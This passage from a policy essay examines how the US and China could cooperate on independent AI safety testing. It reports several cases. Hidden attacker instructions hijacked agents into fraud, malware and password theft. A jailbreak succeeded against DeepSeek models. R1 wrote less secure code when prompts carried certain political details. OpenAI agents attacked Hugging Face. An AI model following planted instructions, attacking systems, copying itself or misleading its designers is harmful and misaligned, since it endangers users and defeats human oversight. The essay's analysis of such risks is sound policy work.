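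The participants have asked for outside evaluation since their first statement, in which they wanted governments to require independent audits of frontier developers' security and model safety. In Venice, they discussed how rival states could check each other's claims, for example through audits, software that records what a developer does, and features built into chips. In Shanghai, they called for outside testing before deployment and for an international body through which national safety authorities could agree on test methods.

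The Beijing statement of March 2024 says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. It adds that a system should not be able to mislead its designers about whether it could do these things. OpenAI's agents came close to crossing at least one of these red lines when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But the scientists who signed the statement had no authority to decide whether the agents had crossed one, and no government had adopted the list as law.

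The meetings may have influenced official policy, though this is hard to prove. Yao and another participant, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presented in February 2025 as its counterpart to foreign safety institutes. China's 2024 national AI safety framework also lists losing control of AI as a risk. But the same scientists advise Chinese officials through other routes, so the risk might have been included without any meeting abroad.

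Unofficial talks can give one government useful information, which can make the other suspicious of them. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials argue safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and weaknesses. They were discussing official talks, but a Chinese security officer could draw the same conclusion about a scientist's trip to unofficial talks in Venice. Participants can reduce this risk by discussing test methods and published research instead of unreleased models.

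### Chinese standards and company promises

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also builds models, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. Its co-author was Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and explains Chinese policy to foreign readers. A Western safety team would recognise most of the method. The developer identifies severe risks, tests its model for them, and compares the results with two thresholds:

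- Below the yellow line, the company may deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- Between the yellow and red lines, it needs stronger safeguards and must control who can use the model.
- Above the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

The framework includes third-party audit among its oversight measures, but it does not require companies to hire an auditor. It also leaves open the questions that have caused the most trouble in the United States, such as who pays the auditor and who can publish the findings.

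The laboratory used the method to test Chinese and American models in a companion report. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most also belonged there for biological and chemical risks. The hacking result is from mid-2025 and is a poor guide to current models, but the report shows that a Chinese institute was willing to publish awkward findings about Chinese models. However, the laboratory also develops models, so METR would not count it as independent of the industry.

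In November 2025 Concordia launched a monitoring platform that covered 50 models from 15 Chinese, American and European developers. It measures each model's abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, along with signs that people might lose control of it, and weighs these against the strength of the model's safeguards. A capable model with weak safeguards gets a worse score than an equally capable one that refuses dangerous requests. The scores come mainly from automated benchmarks and share their weaknesses, but they let readers compare DeepSeek with Anthropic on a single scale designed by a non-American organization.

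In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, also signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body with close links to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support safety research. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, saw these promises as a sign that Chinese and Western firms were converging.

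The main difference from the Seoul commitments is that the Chinese companies did not promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk, publish a framework around them, or hold back a model that exceeded them. Zhipu did sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024, but no Chinese company was among the 12 whose published safety policies METR compared in December 2025. A large Chinese developer would fill much of this gap by adopting the Shanghai framework and publishing its own thresholds.

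Chinese companies may see less need for such documents because the state already regulates them more closely before release. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must generally pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 official technical standard, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer. The company can run the assessment itself or hire an outside firm, so China has a market for third-party testing. But much of the assessment concerns political and other prohibited content, so a model could pass and still be good at designing a virus.

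The AI Industry Alliance is an imperfect counterpart to the Frontier Model Forum because it has links to a ministry. These links could help if Beijing wanted an agreement between the two bodies, since the alliance could probably get official approval quickly. But they would also make the Forum's members more reluctant to share a collection of jailbreaks with the alliance.

### Testing Chinese models without permission

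Western evaluators can examine a Chinese open-weight model without an invitation. CAISI tested three from DeepSeek on its own servers, compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, and published the results in September 2025. In one group of tests, AI agents working on ordinary tasks came across hidden instructions from an attacker. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.

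These differences are large enough to matter to anyone who builds an agent on a DeepSeek model. A Chinese official would also notice that CAISI measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and compared their prices with those of American rivals. The US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, welcomed the evaluation as evidence that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The security results could still be correct, but the department that published them is also responsible for promoting American exports.

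A private test from January 2025 shows why the choice of comparison matters. Researchers at the American technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated method to attack DeepSeek's R1 model with 50 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. All 50 attacks succeeded. The success rate was 26 per cent against one of OpenAI's models and 96 per cent against Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. The gap between DeepSeek and Meta is two requests, too small to mean much. A reader who saw only the comparison with OpenAI might have concluded that weak safeguards were a Chinese problem.

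METR instead measures how much work a model can do by itself. It judged that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were roughly level with the best American models of late 2024. Such comparisons help governments everywhere estimate how long they have before a dangerous ability first seen in a closed American model appears in one that anybody can download. Chinese developers have since released new generations of models, so evaluators have to keep repeating the comparison.

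Chinese evaluators do not have the same opportunity with the leading American models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their best models private and do not offer their services in China. Evaluators such as Concordia can test some American models through a paid interface, but they cannot fine-tune them freely or study their internal states. The Chinese government could reasonably ask why it should accept Americans testing DeepSeek more deeply than any Chinese body can test Claude.

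### What published parameters leave out

In November 2025, CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that DeepSeek's R1 was more likely to write insecure code when a request included certain political details. Without these details, about 19 per cent of the code had serious security flaws. The figure rose to about 27 per cent when the request described an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location had nothing to do with the programming task.

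CrowdStrike could not tell why. It thought the most likely explanation was an accidental side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and it had no evidence that DeepSeek had intended this. An investigator would need to see the training data and test earlier versions of the model to find out. Apollo Research has this kind of access at OpenAI.

The published model may also differ from the service most people use. DeepSeek has reported that its own service also filters conversations for risks, so tests of the model alone probably overstate the danger to users of DeepSeek's app. They are a more accurate measure of the danger when a company runs the downloaded model without a filter, or when a criminal removes the filter.

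A model's parameters reveal least about how its developer behaves. They don't show, for example, how well the developer protects users' data. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open over the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys. Testing the model would not have revealed the mistake. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

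The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, tries to judge companies' practices from public documents and a questionnaire. In July 2025 it gave DeepSeek and Zhipu an F for safety, while no American company scored above a C+. Such grades pressure companies to publish more, but they may penalise a company that does careful work and says little about it.

DeepSeek has shown that it will answer outsiders' questions when it wants something in return. Before the journal *Nature* published its paper on R1 in September 2025, reviewers asked for more details, and DeepSeek added information about the training data and the model's safety. The reviewers could not inspect the company's records, but they had bargaining power that did not depend on the US government, because DeepSeek wanted the scientific prestige of publication. Journals and conferences could ask for more in the same way, such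 as an independent repeat of the main safety tests.

### Legal barriers and mistrust

A Western evaluator seeking METR's kind of access to a Chinese developer would face legal risks that METR does not face at Anthropic. Since 2023, China's counter-espionage law has covered documents and data that concern "national security and interests", a phrase it does not define precisely. The American firm Mintz Group investigates companies for its clients, which is similar to auditing them. In March 2023, Chinese authorities raided the firm's Beijing office and detained five Chinese employees.

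A US government advisory in late 2026 warned businesses about new Chinese regulations, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). It warned that companies could get into legal trouble for checking their supply chains, and that China might prevent some managers and staff from entering or leaving the country. China's commerce ministry replied that the rules target no particular country. The advisory does not mention AI evaluators, but asking a developer where it gets its chips would be similar to a supply-chain check.

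Chinese evaluators also have legal reasons to be careful about what they share abroad. Rules from 2021 forbid people to give details of undisclosed flaws in network products to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a researcher in Beijing found a jailbreak that worked on both Alibaba's Qwen and Anthropic's Claude, she could probably tell each company about its own model. Sending the details to METR would be risky, though it is unclear whether the rules cover jailbreaks.

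American export controls also restrict cooperation. In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, the US government put the company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. In March it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped host the scientists' meeting on red lines a year earlier. Americans may still talk to a listed organisation, but the listing makes lawyers at American universities and companies nervous about any joint project with it.

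Newer rules could make the testing itself harder. In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in other countries. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving customers in China must now identify who will use the chips. Running large open-weight models takes a lot of computing power, so a Chinese safety group that rents chips abroad could lose access along with the developers the rule targets.

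Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools trained on sensitive data that can be used for hacking, according to *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (News, 2026). If these controls covered model parameters, Chinese companies might stop publishing their most dangerous models. Fewer criminals could then download these models, but Western evaluators would lose their only direct way to test them.

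Even without legal barriers, evaluators have good reasons not to share some tests. A thorough set of questions about growing a virus includes the correct answers, and a realistic hacking test may contain a working attack. A test can also reveal what its designers fear, which is useful to an opponent's intelligence service.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of cooperation in several fields of research. The paper finds shared protocols and methods for verifying claims more promising than most other work, because they reveal less and do little to strengthen a rival's models. Some of its authors work for the Safe AI Forum, so they have an interest in cooperation, but the distinction between more and less risky areas is useful in practice.

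Evaluators in Beijing and Berkeley could agree on how to measure whether an agent can copy itself to another computer, how many attempts to allow, and how to count cheating. Each would then write its own tasks, run them on its own country's models and publish the results, without having to share its tasks or models. The software could be public, and American export controls generally do not apply to published information. However, neither side could be sure the other had run the tests honestly. They could check part of the work by both testing the same open-weight models and comparing their scores.

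Private groups have arranged harder cooperation between rivals before. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that American seismologists could set up instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The two governments had no such arrangement. The instruments recorded ground tremors, which revealed nothing about how a warhead worked. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987, it made the Americans switch the instruments off. But the project had shown that scientists could take such measurements on a rival's territory, and in 1988 the two governments jointly measured each other's nuclear explosions.

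The American group succeeded partly because the Soviet leadership wanted a ban on nuclear tests and saw the visitors as helpful. An AI evaluator would need a similar political opening. Singapore has tried to offer neutral ground, and in 2025 it hosted a conference where Chinese and Western researchers agreed on priorities for safety research. But its neutrality has limits. In November 2026 it joined the United States and eight other partners, including Britain and Japan, in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and stopping the theft or smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groups.

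### The official dialogue since September 2026

The US and Chinese governments opened an official channel on AI in 2026. After agreeing at a summit in May to resume talks on AI safety, they held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026, citing the Chinese commerce ministry). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while the Chinese government still uses the term AI.

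Neither government has announced a role for private evaluators or independent scientists. Their best opening is Bessent's statement on 10 November that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The officials in charge work mainly on trade and finance, so they will need technical advice. Much of what the United States could share about testing comes from METR, Apollo Research and other private bodies.

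People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the incident channel was not working by mid-November and that contact still depended largely on senior officials calling each other. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts think the two countries could cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management despite their mistrust. But officials must first decide what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash would count, and who would answer the call at each end.

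The clearest result of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November was an agreement, described afterwards by Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the same interview, he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers were using them. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. No evaluator could check compliance with it from outside the armed forces.

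The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, and earlier that month the two sides were still discussing the agenda and participants, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. On 4 December, the Chinese foreign ministry was again criticising American export controls, which US officials refuse to negotiate in these talks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

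The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes in the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the Chinese and American governments use their talks to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The Shanghai framework and the American companies' safety policies already have enough in common to provide a first draft, and officials could compare them without revealing secrets.

Outside investigators could be most useful after an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says that if AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese or American systems, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that the attack was not deliberate. Records like the transcripts METR and Redwood Research studied at OpenAI could help, because they show what the agents were trying to do. But each government would probably reject an account of those records from the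 other country's investigators. The two governments could choose a few investigators from each country in advance and agree on which records those investigators may see, since they are unlikely to agree on either in the days after an attack.
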